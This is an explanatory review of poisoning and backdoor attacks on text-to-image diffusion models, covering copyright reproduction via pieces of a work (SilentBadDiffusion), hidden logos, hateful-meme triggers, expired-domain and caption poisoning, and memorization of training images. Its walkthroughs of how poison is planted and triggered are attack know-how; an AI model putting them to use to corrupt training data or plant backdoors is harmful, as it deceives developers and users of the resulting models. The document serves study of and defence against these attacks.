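# Poisoning image generators to emit copyrighted, unsafe or promotional content

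## What is a poisoned image generator, and how does the poison get in?

A poisoned image generator makes pictures from written prompts, but an attacker has altered its training pictures or its internal numbers (weights) so that it produces content the user didn't ask for. The generators studied are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, guided by a text prompt. Researchers mostly attack Stable Diffusion, a family of models that Stability AI lets anyone download. Their experiments have produced copied works, unrequested advertising and hateful pictures.

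*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes a model reproduce a copyrighted picture. The researchers split the picture into pieces, built a new picture around each piece, and mixed the new pictures into a training set. None of the planted pictures closely resembled the original, but a model trained on the mixture could redraw it when a prompt named all the pieces together, even when planted pictures made up only 0.20% of the set.

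In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended a logo into the pictures of a dataset and left the captions unchanged. They describe a scenario in which someone trains a model on that dataset, asks for a photo of a backpack on a sunny hill, and gets a backpack with a company's logo on it.

In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) altered Stable Diffusion so that the prompt "a photo of a cat" produced images resembling Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that fringe communities have turned into a hateful meme. Twenty poisoned pictures were enough for every meme they tried, and five were enough for some.

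In the first two experiments, the attacker supplied pictures and captions, and somebody else did the training. In the third, the attacker also did the training, which makes an attack much easier.

### How a diffusion model learns from captioned pictures

Training starts from a large collection of pictures with captions. For each pair, the training program compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, z, and turns the caption into another set of numbers, c. It picks a noise level t at random and mixes random noise ε into z, which gives a noisy version zₜ. The network receives zₜ, t and c, and has to predict the noise that went in. Its error, the "loss", is

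L = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² ]

where ε̂ is the network's prediction and E means the average over pictures, noise levels and random draws of noise. In words: the loss is the average squared difference between the noise the program added and the noise the network predicted. Training nudges the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, in whatever direction makes L smaller. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. A decoder then expands the result into a full picture.

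Poisoning is possible because the formula has no term for truth, ownership or decency. If enough pictures of statues carry the caption "cat", the network lowers its loss by associating statue features with the word. It also learns to predict a logo regardless of the caption if that logo recurs in pictures whose captions never mention it, because doing so lowers the loss. Memorization, where a model stores a training picture closely enough to reproduce it, comes from the same process.

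*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in training current image generators: pretraining on huge numbers of captioned pictures, supervised fine-tuning on a smaller curated set, and training on human preferences, where people choose the better of two pictures and the model shifts towards their choices. Of the 14 models surveyed, none had reported the third stage before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 had it.

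The extra stage can weaken earlier poison. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning so that one ordinary word in a prompt produced images of a particular politician. They then trained it further with a clean reward model, and the effect faded. But every prompt in that clean training contained the poisoned word, and a developer who doesn't know which word an attacker chose couldn't target the training as well.

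### Fine-tuning, personalization and adapters

Few people can afford pretraining, so most start from a general-purpose generator, called a base model, and fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on a smaller dataset, usually with the same loss. This helps an attacker because the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of a smaller training set. That share is called the poisoning ratio. A hundred poisoned images are 0.00001% of a set of one billion but 2% of a set of five thousand.

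Personalization goes further in the same direction. It is fine-tuning on a few pictures so that the model learns one subject or style, say a particular dog, and there are two main methods. Textual inversion leaves every weight of the model as it was and learns only a new "word", a short list of numbers that stands for the dog whenever the user types a placeholder. DreamBooth changes the weights themselves. The user captions the pictures with a rare identifier and an ordinary noun ("a [identifier] dog"), and training minimizes

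L(pictures of this dog) + λ · L(pictures of other dogs)

where L is the noise-prediction loss from above. The second term stops the model from turning all dogs into this one, and λ sets how much it counts. Both methods have a familiar failure: if all the reference pictures show the same sofa, the sofa may turn up in the results though no prompt mentions it. Jang and colleagues point to this failure as a relative of their logo attack.

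A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a base model to give it a style, subject or ability. It is a way of storing changes and not a third method of personalization; people often run DreamBooth and save the result as an adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W + αBA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A a short, wide one, and α a strength setting (at zero the base model returns unchanged). The saving is large. A matrix W with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns holds 1,048,576 numbers. If B has 1,024 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,024 columns, the two together hold 16,384 numbers, about 1.6% as many. Small files are easy to share, and nobody can read off from the numbers in B and A which pictures produced them.

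### What the attacker controls

Data poisoning means planting training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a set condition is met, and the trigger is the word, phrase or meaning in a prompt that sets it off. Wang and colleagues used data poisoning to create a backdoor, whose trigger is a prompt that names all the pieces. The logo attack of Jang and colleagues uses poisoning without a backdoor, since the logo appears in images generated from ordinary prompts. Someone who can edit a model's weights directly can also install a backdoor without any poisoned data. Jang and colleagues use the term "backdoor attack" only for attacks that need access to the weights or the generation process, while Wang and colleagues use it for an attack by data alone.

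How much control the attacker has matters more than what the attack is called. The weakest attacker can only add data to the training set. Someone else decides how long training runs, which filters the data must pass and what other images are included, and the attacker can't tell whether the poison worked until the model is finished.

An attacker who trains a model or adapter and then publishes it avoids these problems. Wu, Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker has full control of the fine-tuning. Such an attacker can test the result, notice that prompts for dogs as well as cats now produce the meme, and train again until only prompts for cats do. The attacker must still find a victim, and they describe two ways this could happen. A company downloads the model from a sharing platform because training its own costs too much, or it hires the attacker to do the training.

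Whoever runs the service has no need to poison the model, because they can add words to every prompt, swap one model for another or paste a logo onto finished pictures. A user who sees only the final picture could not tell which of these had happened. Researchers have written little about dishonest operators. In the scenario of Wu, Yu and colleagues, the operator is a victim whose reputation suffers because of the poisoned model's pictures.

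Results from one level do not carry over to another. The five or twenty pictures that sufficed for the hateful memes were the entire fine-tuning set, a poisoning ratio of 100%. That is a fair test of an attacker who publishes a model, but it does not show what twenty pictures would do in someone else's dataset of ten thousand.

### Expired web addresses

The best-known way to poison an image generator is through the pictures it is trained on from the open web. The large datasets behind the early generators are lists of web addresses, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them. LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, lists about five billion addresses with captions. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the picture at an address can change after the list is published. When an owner stops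 paying for a domain name and it lapses, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture at the old address, and every later download of the dataset will include that picture.

In 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets. Pictures on lapsed domains made up 0.71% of LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B, and 6.48% of a face dataset from 2010. An attacker who bought the cheapest domains first could have taken over 0.01% of LAION-400M, roughly 40,000 pictures, for 60 dollars. COYO-700M was released while the researchers were writing the paper, and an attacker with 1,000 dollars could have bought control of 0.1% of it that same day, because domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting addresses.

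To learn whether anyone still downloads these lists, the researchers bought six domains for each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

It is less clear how much this matters for image generators. The new owner of a domain controls the picture but not its caption, which is stored in the published list, so an attacker has to find addresses whose captions already suit the attack. Wang and colleagues miss this when they imagine a copyright holder who buys expired addresses and also rewrites the captions, which would work only if the trainer collected the captions again. Carlini and colleagues also measured the damage on a network that matches pictures to words, not on an image generator. They replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025%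 of the set, and trained the network on it. The network then mislabelled the chosen picture in 60% of cases, which shows how little poison this kind of model needs.

Part of this gap has since closed. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to include a cryptographic hash for each picture, a fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the file changes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But the check can discard many usable pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A trainer who requires a match therefore loses 1.8 million pictures, most of them harmless files that had probably just been resized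 or re-encoded. Hashes also don't protect against pictures that were already poisoned when the maintainers first recorded them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

### Machine-written captions

The other change was a move to machine-written captions, which had little to do with security. Web captions are poor, often just a file name or a scrap of page text, and developers found that generators improve when a vision-language model, a program that describes pictures in words, writes new ones. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024. Three had no usable documentation. Among the rest, every model from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 onwards used machine-written captions, and all of their developers except OpenAI and Google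 used captioning programs that anyone can download.

Recaptioning defeats the crudest kind of poison, the "dirty-label" attack, which might pair an ordinary picture of a statue with the caption "cat". The captioning program replaces the false caption with a true one. "Clean-label" poison survives because its captions are already correct and the poison is in faint changes to the pixels. But the attacker has to tune those changes to the internals of one particular generator, and Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues expect them to have little effect on others. Recaptioning probably helps an attacker who buys an expired domain. The program will describe whatever picture it finds at the address, so the attacker no longer has to choose one that fits the old caption.

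The captioning program can itself be attacked. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues altered pictures in ways people do not notice, so that the program mislabelled them, for example by describing a statue as a cat. This worked more than 70% of the time on each of three public captioning programs, and over 73% of the time on commercial ones from Google and Microsoft. Generators trained on the resulting pairs then produced the wrong object for the targeted word in 94% to 99% of cases, such as sunflowers when asked for a cow. Simple transformations of the pictures before captioning undid most of the alterations, until the researchers designed alterations to survive them. A stronger cleaning method held up better but made the captions worse. These results show that an attacker who can only plant data can make a generator produce the wrong object, but not whether the same method would work for logos or copied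 works.

### Shared datasets, shared models and preference votes

An attacker who uploads a complete fine-tuning dataset has more control than one who buys scattered web addresses. The uploader chooses the pictures, the captions and the poisoning ratio, and then needs only someone willing to train on the dataset. Jang and colleagues study this setting and name Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share models and datasets, as places where it could happen. The attacker still controls only the data, since the downloader runs the training and may mix in other pictures or write new captions.

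The same sites also host finished models and adapters, and an attacker who distributes a poisoned one has the second level of control. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that attacks through whole models are realistic because service owners adopt other people's models from platforms that do not vet them closely.

Preference data is the newest way in. Duan and colleagues planted pairs of pictures in which the "better" one looked innocent but shared hidden features with the concept the attacker wanted to promote, and reached success rates of up to 96.88%. Preference datasets are small because human judgements cost money, so a few poisoned pairs can have a large effect. They assume the attacker has access to the people who supply the data, and do not claim to have verified this, so their result does not show that an outsider could get such pairs into a real company's data.

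### Attacks outside research

A brief search of news coverage found no documented case in which someone outside research poisoned an image generator to make it copy a work, show a logo or produce hateful pictures. Incident databases may hold cases that the press missed. Carlini and colleagues looked for real uses of the attack they had described and also found none. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures, but its owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

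The nearest thing to a poisoning campaign is artists' resistance to image generators. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago group that includes Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, alters a picture so that models trained on it fail to pick up the artist's style. Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage models, so that those trained on enough of its pictures start to confuse, for instance, dogs with cats. According to the French article *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*, people have downloaded the two tools nearly nine million times. The startup Spawning offers a blunter tool, Kudurru, which detects mass harvesting of pictures from a website and lets the owner send back pictures that do not match the request. More than a thousand websites had joined when TRT World published *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*, an agency report from before Nightshade's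 release.

People have therefore very probably poisoned image data deliberately and in large quantities, but it is unknown whether this has changed any commercial generator. We cannot tell from a tool's downloads how many altered pictures reached a training set, and developers have ways to respond. PCtipp's *Schutz gegen KI-generierte Kunst überlistet* reports that LightShed, a program by academic researchers, overcame Nightshade's protection with 99.98% accuracy in tests. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that AI companies filter and review their data long before training, which makes commercial systems considerably harder to poison than the movement's supporters hope. The artists also want to spoil models built with work taken from them, whereas the attacks above leave the model working well but make it serve someone else's interests.

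Slightly more cases have been reported for text models. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that spreads false statements for chatbots to absorb, and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. That may not have involved training, since a search summary can repeat a false page it has just retrieved. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than 100 dollars to make a downloadable language model write code that lets an intruder take over a machine. This was a demonstration, and she controlled the training. Someone who did the same to an image model for profit would have no reason to announce it, and a stray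 logo on a backpack is easy to mistake for chance, so the lack of reported cases involving image models is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

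## Why do image generators reproduce pictures from their training data?

A diffusion model that has memorized a picture can produce a near-copy of it from a short prompt. Stable Diffusion, for example, reproduced the portrait from the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz's Wikipedia page almost exactly when prompted with her name. Sometimes the model copies only part of a picture, such as a sofa or a background, into an otherwise new scene. A learned style or character resembles the training pictures more loosely. Stable Diffusion can draw a recognizable Barack Obama although no single training picture matches the result. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on removing memorized content from adapters, cites earlier work showing that copied parts are harder to detect and suppress than copies of whole pictures.

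### Extracting whole pictures

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 would produce near-copies of whole training pictures. They used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training set as prompts and generated 500 pictures per caption, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected memorization and compared the result with the training set.

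Ninety-four pictures passed a strict test of pixel-by-pixel distance. Inspection by eye brought the total to 109, or perhaps 107, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. More than half showed a recognizable person, and most of the rest were products, logos or posters. About 35% had an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse.

That is roughly one success per 3,200 captions, and these were the captions most likely to succeed. The experiment therefore shows that copying happens, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that extraction methods generally depend on outside help, such as known captions, access to the training set or filtering on a huge scale.

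Imagen, a generator that Google had not released, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures that Nasr and colleagues tried. They call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the two tests are hard to compare because the Imagen test covered only the top of the duplication list. Their test on unusual pictures gives better evidence. Imagen reproduced three of 500 pictures that each occurred only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual pictures in its own. Imagen had more weights, trained for longer and used a smaller dataset, and any of these could explain the difference.

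### The SSCD score and its threshold

Pixel distance is a poor way to find copied parts. If a model moves a copied sofa a little to the left, most of the pixels change. Most later studies therefore use the SSCD score, which comes from a network built for copy detection. The network f turns a picture into a list of numbers. During its training it sees altered versions of the same picture, for example cropped or recoloured ones, and learns to give them similar lists while keeping the lists of different pictures apart. The score for two pictures x and y is

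s(x, y) = f(x) · f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

which is 1 for identical pictures and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, compared ten copy detectors on ten datasets. The detector SSCD did best on four of the five datasets they had built to contain copied pieces. They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 9,000 pictures, chosen at random from 12 million of its training pictures, and searched all 12 million for matches to the pictures it generated. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, had similarity scores above 0.5, and the researchers found a good deal of copying when they looked at these. The search must have missed some copies, because the model had trained on more than two billion pictures.

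The familiar threshold of 0.5 comes from that inspection. The researchers chose it by eye from one model's output and did not calibrate it against court decisions. Other researchers adopted it, but some use a different number. Marion and Wu (2026), for example, count a picture as memorized only above 0.6 in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*.

The score can miss copies and can also flag pictures that aren't copies. Somepalli and colleagues also tested a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted into classes. Its pictures scored up to 0.65 against training photos, yet they found no exact copies. The highest scores came from classes whose pictures look much alike, such as theatre curtains and bananas. In a later paper, the same group found false matches among pictures with plain textures, similar styles or cartoon figures.

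A copied detail can also go unnoticed because the score is computed from the whole picture. If a generated picture copies a car from one photo and a tree from another, and the two photos are far apart in the space of f, the new picture can't be very close to both.

The studies cited by Wang and colleagues, whose attack rebuilds a protected picture from planted pieces, do not establish their claim that a similarity score above 0.5 "indicates copyright infringement". A network that compares pictures has no information about who owns a work, whether the user had permission or which elements the law protects. It would give a high score to a faithful copy of Hokusai's *Great Wave*, which is long out of copyright, and might well give a low one to a protected cartoon character in a new pose. Whether a model that can reproduce a picture "contains" a copy of it is a separate legal dispute.

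*Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (Man, Wei and Chen, 2025) measures how much a model's outputs depend on a work, rather than how closely they resemble it. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model to learn the work and another to forget it, then check how far the outputs of each copy shift. A large shift suggests that the work influenced the original model. Across four models, the method ranked a suspect work above a clean one more than 80% of the time on average. This is useful evidence about training, but the paper defines infringement as this kind of dependence, which is its own definition rather than a court's.

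### Duplicates and captions

There is good evidence that image generators copy pictures that occur many times in the training set, but a model can also memorize pictures without duplicates if it has few enough to learn from. Somepalli and colleagues trained two models without captions, on 300 and 3,000 celebrity portraits, and compared them with an existing model trained on the full set of about 30,000. The model trained on 300 portraits copied nearly all the time, and the one trained on 3,000 did so occasionally. With the full set, the generated faces were no closer to the training portraits than those portraits were to each other. The two small sets were unlikely to contain any duplicates, so duplication probably doesn't explain the copying in those models.

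Stable Diffusion copied some of its training pictures even though it was trained on billions of them. In the subset that researchers searched, a randomly chosen picture occurred 11.6 times on average, while pictures that the model had closely copied occurred 34.1 times. Copying seems to depend on some pictures being repeated more than others. If every picture occurred a thousand times and training ran for the same number of steps, the model would be the same as if each had occurred once.

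Captions matter about as much as duplication. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) found about 50 pictures that each occurred at least 250 times in a slice of Stable Diffusion's training data. Version 1.4 copied some of them, but only those whose duplicates had similar captions.

To test how captions affect copying, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a small photo collection with four kinds of caption. The model copied least when every picture had the same caption, "An image", and most when a captioning program had described each picture individually. Unique strings of random words fell in between. The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory, and a key works better if it relates to the picture.

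They also fine-tuned the model on 10,000 web pictures and recorded the SSCD score that the top 5% of generated pictures exceeded. It was 0.638 when no picture was deliberately repeated and 0.663 when some pictures, each with its caption, were five times as likely to come up in training. Drawing the captions at random from about twenty alternatives per picture lowered these scores to 0.420 and 0.470. In this experiment, varying the captions lowered the score far more than removing the repeats did. The long training may partly explain this, since at 16 pictures per step for 100,000 steps, the model was trained on each picture an average of 160 times even without duplicates.

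Ordinary prompts can produce matches too. The researchers ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared the results with about 400 million training pictures. About 1.2% of the generated images scored above 0.5. The true rate could be higher or lower, because this figure includes some of the false matches described above and the search covered only about 40% of the training set.

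### When in training does copying begin?

In theory, a diffusion model should do nothing but copy. Its training loss rewards it for predicting the noise in a noisy picture, which amounts to guessing the clean picture underneath. Suppose there are n training pictures x₁, …, xₙ, and the program makes a noisy picture y by multiplying one of them by a factor a and adding noise of variance σ². The guess with the lowest average error is

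x̂(y) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − a·xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. This is an average of the training pictures in which those closest to y count most. Towards the end of generation σ becomes very small, the nearest picture takes almost all the weight, and the result is that picture. A picture that occurs k times in the training set appears k times in the sum, so it gets k times the weight.

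Real generators mostly produce new pictures, so training never gets them to this ideal solution. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained small networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale portraits of 32 by 32 pixels. With a network of four million weights, picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many portraits there were. Copies appeared only after roughly 300 steps per portrait, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 portraits and three million for 10,000. A developer who stops training between these two points gets good pictures without copies, and the gap widens as the dataset grows.

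Their explanation is that a network learns broad, smooth patterns first, such as how faces generally look. It learns the sharp adjustments that single out individual portraits much later, and later still when there are more portraits. This delay remained when every training step used all the portraits, so it isn't just because each portrait comes up less often in a large set.

Doubling a network's width roughly halved both the time it took to improve and the time before it began to copy. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that models with more weights also keep memorizing up to larger dataset sizes before they start to produce new pictures. Beyond some dataset size, a network has too few weights to memorize the set. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the change from memorizing to producing new pictures as abrupt, with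 the share of memorized outputs dropping from nearly all to nearly none as the dataset grows.

Marion and Wu repeated such tests on small colour photos, with networks of 3 million to 201 million weights, and again found that copying began later with larger datasets and sooner with larger networks. They think big generators rarely memorize because developers stop training long before copying would begin, and they consider the question "largely resolved". They also found that FID, the usual measure of picture quality, did not reveal when copying began. FID compares generated and real pictures as groups, and it behaved the same way whether the real pictures were training photos or unseen ones, even as the network started to copy.

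"Largely resolved" seems too strong for the cases that matter here, because neither experiment repeated chosen pictures or used written captions, the two conditions behind the copies in Stable Diffusion. The results explain well why most pictures aren't memorized, but not which few will be. A model that is far from memorizing its whole dataset can already have memorized a portrait that occurs several hundred times in it.

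### What reduces it

Removing duplicate pictures from the training data only partly prevents copying. Nasr and colleagues trained small models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photos, and recovered 1,280 of them from about a million generated pictures. After removing 5,275 near-duplicates and retraining, they still recovered 986. They expect a larger effect on web-scale datasets, where copying is more strongly correlated with duplication. They also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any single picture can influence the weights, but training failed every time.

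Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 copied almost none of the heavily repeated pictures that version 1.4 had copied. One possible explanation is that the developers of 2.1 had removed duplicates from the training data. Kim and No (2026) offer another in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*. The text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, always works with 77 positions, and in version 1.4 it fills the unused ones by repeating the end-of-text marker. That marker carries a summary of the whole prompt, so a short prompt gives the generator dozens of nearly identical summaries, each of which strengthens the link to a memorized picture. All the prompts that earlier studies had found to yield copies used fewer than 40 positions.

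Version 2.1 switched to an encoder that fills the empty positions differently, apparently for reasons unrelated to copying. The developers changed the data at the same time, so comparing the two versions can't show how much each change contributed. Kim and No showed that the encoder matters by itself. When they replaced the filler in version 1.4 and blanked out the end marker, copying fell sharply without retraining, and picture quality held up.

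Other remedies also work on a finished model. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, steer the removal of noise away from the memorized picture while keeping the result close to the prompt, and report good results on two model architectures. Shortening captions is a simple option during training. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that five-word captions cut its measure of copying by about 32% in Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures.

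Most of this evidence comes from old models. Kim and No chose Stable Diffusion 1.4 because nearly all other researchers had used it, and they write that nobody had yet systematically examined newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization. Newer models tend to have more weights, which should increase copying, but their training data is also often better filtered, and the experiments on tiny photos can't show which effect is stronger.

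### Causing it on purpose

An attacker who plants training data can create the conditions that lead to accidental copying, and repeating a picture often enough doesn't take many copies. Most of the copies that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion came from pictures that occurred at least 100 times in its training set. A hundred copies would be less than one in a million of the 160 million pictures they counted there. They had searched among heavily duplicated pictures, so fewer repeats might sometimes be enough. They also planted pictures of random noise in a training set, and some left the strongest trace their test could register after only two insertions. But the test measured the model's error on those pictures and did not show that the model would ever draw them.

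A program that removes duplicates could find a protected picture that an attacker had planted a hundred times. The attacks of Wang and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues leave such a program much less to find, because the planted pictures share only a piece of the work or a logo.

The captions are harder for an attacker to control, since a developer may replace them all with machine-written ones. Replacing them doesn't necessarily break the link between caption and picture. In fine-tuning tests by Somepalli and colleagues, models copied the most when each picture had one accurate machine-written description. Giving each picture many different descriptions weakened the link, and a developer can do that without knowing which pictures an attacker planted.

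## How can a model be made to reproduce a protected picture it was never shown whole?

A developer can filter out whole copies of a protected picture, but two papers from 2024 describe ways to make a model reproduce the picture without planting any in its training data. Wang and colleagues cut the picture into pieces and hide each piece in a different scene, a method they named SilentBadDiffusion. In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues plant pictures that look like something else but that a generator compresses into almost the same numbers as the protected one. Each paper suggests something close to the other's method as future work.

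### An owner who wants to be copied

The attacker in SilentBadDiffusion is a copyright owner looking for grounds to sue. The owner finds out where a company gets its training pictures, plants the poison there and waits for the model's release. Then the owner tries prompts until the model draws the protected work, and takes the result to court. As an example of such lawsuits, Wang and colleagues cite Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, although Getty sued over the use of its photos and had not planted anything. They assume that clear proof of copying would probably win the case, even for an owner who had planted the poison.

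This attacker can choose which picture to target. An illustrator with 500 works, for example, can pick the one that is easiest to split into separate parts. The researchers picked their targets at random, so their results may understate what a careful owner could achieve.

The attack has to meet two conditions:

F(M(y), x) > δ

F(p, x) < τ for every planted picture p

Here x is the protected work, y is the attacker's prompt, M is the model after training on clean and planted pictures together, and F is a similarity score. The model's output must closely resemble the work, but none of the planted pictures may do so. The researchers use the SSCD score for F and set δ to 0.5. They set τ slightly below the score of the clean picture that most resembles the work. This makes the planted pictures hard to filter out by similarity, because a cut-off low enough to remove them would also remove clean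 pictures.

For 400 works from a Pokémon dataset, the clean picture most similar to the work had an average SSCD similarity score of 0.4863, and the most similar planted picture averaged 0.4427. If the whole training set were sorted by similarity to the work, the first planted picture would rank about eighteenth on average.

A score below 0.5 can't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the planted pictures raise no copyright problem. They also scored two pictures from the Getty lawsuit, a Getty photo and the generated picture that allegedly copies it, and got 0.47, which they take as support for their threshold. But 0.47 is below 0.5, so by their rule the generated picture in a real copyright case is not a copy. The Getty score is also only slightly above the average for the planted pictures.

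### One picture in five pieces

Suppose the work is a painting of a harbour with a red lighthouse, a crooked pier, a yellow rowing boat, a black dog and a striped umbrella. A vision-language model lists and briefly describes these five elements. A segmentation program, which traces the outlines of objects, cuts each one out of the painting. A language model then writes captions for new pictures, with one of the five descriptions in each caption. In one, the red lighthouse might stand behind a field of tulips. An inpainting model, which fills in the missing parts of a picture, paints the new scene around the cut-out lighthouse. If the result resembles the painting too much, the inpainting model makes another.

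The works in the experiments were Pokémon pictures, with an average of 4.64 elements each, and pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, with an average of 4.95. In one series of tests, Wang and colleagues planted an average of 118 pictures per work, or about 24 for each element. The planted pictures all have different backgrounds and accurate captions, so a filter that looks for duplicates or false captions would catch few of them.

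Someone else then trains the model. The 24 lighthouse pictures share little except the lighthouse and the words that describe it, so the network can lower its loss by learning to draw this particular lighthouse whenever those words appear. A model memorizes a repeated picture in the same way, but here only part of the picture repeats.

Finally, the attacker enters a prompt that names all five elements. No planted picture contained more than one of them, but the model learned during pretraining to combine several named things in one scene, so it draws the lighthouse, pier, boat, dog and umbrella together. A user who asked only for a red lighthouse would probably get one like the lighthouse in the painting, without the rest of the scene.

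A list of five objects doesn't fix a composition, since the boat could be on either side of the pier. In *CopyrightShield*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why the result still resembles the original. They found that a model also learns where an element sits in a picture and which way it faces. When they rotated the training pictures in the same direction, the model's pictures rotated too. When they varied the direction but kept the prompt the same, the model stopped memorizing the features. SilentBadDiffusion builds the new scene around the cut-out, which presumably stays where it was on the canvas, so the planted pictures would also contain the painting's layout, one element at a time.

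The planted pictures contain parts of the protected work. The lighthouse among the tulips is a piece of the painting itself, and someone who knew the painting might recognize it. Wang and colleagues call the planted pictures non-infringing because their SSCD scores are low, but SSCD can miss a copied detail. This matters less for the attacker they have in mind, who owns the work and may cut it up, than for an outsider, who would be copying someone else's work.

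The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the captions are the practical difficulty, because an attacker who takes over a web address doesn't control the stored caption. If the company writes its own captions, the attacker can't be sure that the lighthouse will be described the same way every time, or at all.

### How often did the attack succeed?

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 in two situations. In one, someone fine-tunes the model on 842 Pokémon pictures to make a Pokémon generator, and the protected work is another picture from the same dataset. In the other, someone continues the model's general training on 3,000 web pictures, and the protected work comes from a collection of Midjourney pictures. For each situation and each poisoning ratio, Wang and colleagues targeted 20 works, one at a time, and trained the model for 100 passes through the data.

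The researchers then generated 100 pictures with the attack prompt. The copyright infringement rate (CIR) is the share of these that scored above 0.5 when compared with the work. It is a technical measure, not a legal finding. They also generated nine pictures at the start of every training pass. The first-attack epoch (FAE) is the first pass at which one of the nine scored above 0.5, so a lower number means the attack succeeded earlier.

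| | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIR, Pokémon | 9.14% | 32.85% | 37.28% |
| CIR, Midjourney | 17.14% | 47.61% | 55.24% |
| FAE, Pokémon | 61.36 | 51.06 | 44.53 |
| FAE, Midjourney | 49.62 | 35.57 | 32.08 |

Even the lowest of these success rates, 9%, is enough for the imagined lawsuit, because the owner needs only one good copy and can generate as many pictures as they like. The length of training may be a bigger obstacle. In the Midjourney tests with a poisoning ratio of 10%, the first copy appeared after about 36 training passes on average, so a developer who stopped after 20 would often have released a model that couldn't yet reproduce the work.

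These ratios also require many planted pictures. Ten percent of the larger dataset is more than 300 pictures for a single work, and the success rate falls steeply when the share is smaller.

Users would be unlikely to notice the poisoning, because with ordinary prompts the poisoned models had about the same FID as models fine-tuned on clean data. Guo and colleagues found that attacked models had a slightly worse FID than the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 54.8 against 52.6 for Pokémon and 61.3 against 58.7 for the Midjourney setting.

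The paper gives no CIR for models fine-tuned on clean data, only sample pictures, which leaves a gap in the Pokémon tests. Pictures in that dataset look so alike that the closest clean one already averages 0.4863, so a model that had learned only the general look of Pokémon might sometimes score above 0.5 by chance. The researchers also tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which failed to reproduce the work from the dataset's own captions, from the attack prompt or from prompts that a program had optimized to produce a copy. These tests rule out that the model could already draw the work before fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning could still account for some of the successes.

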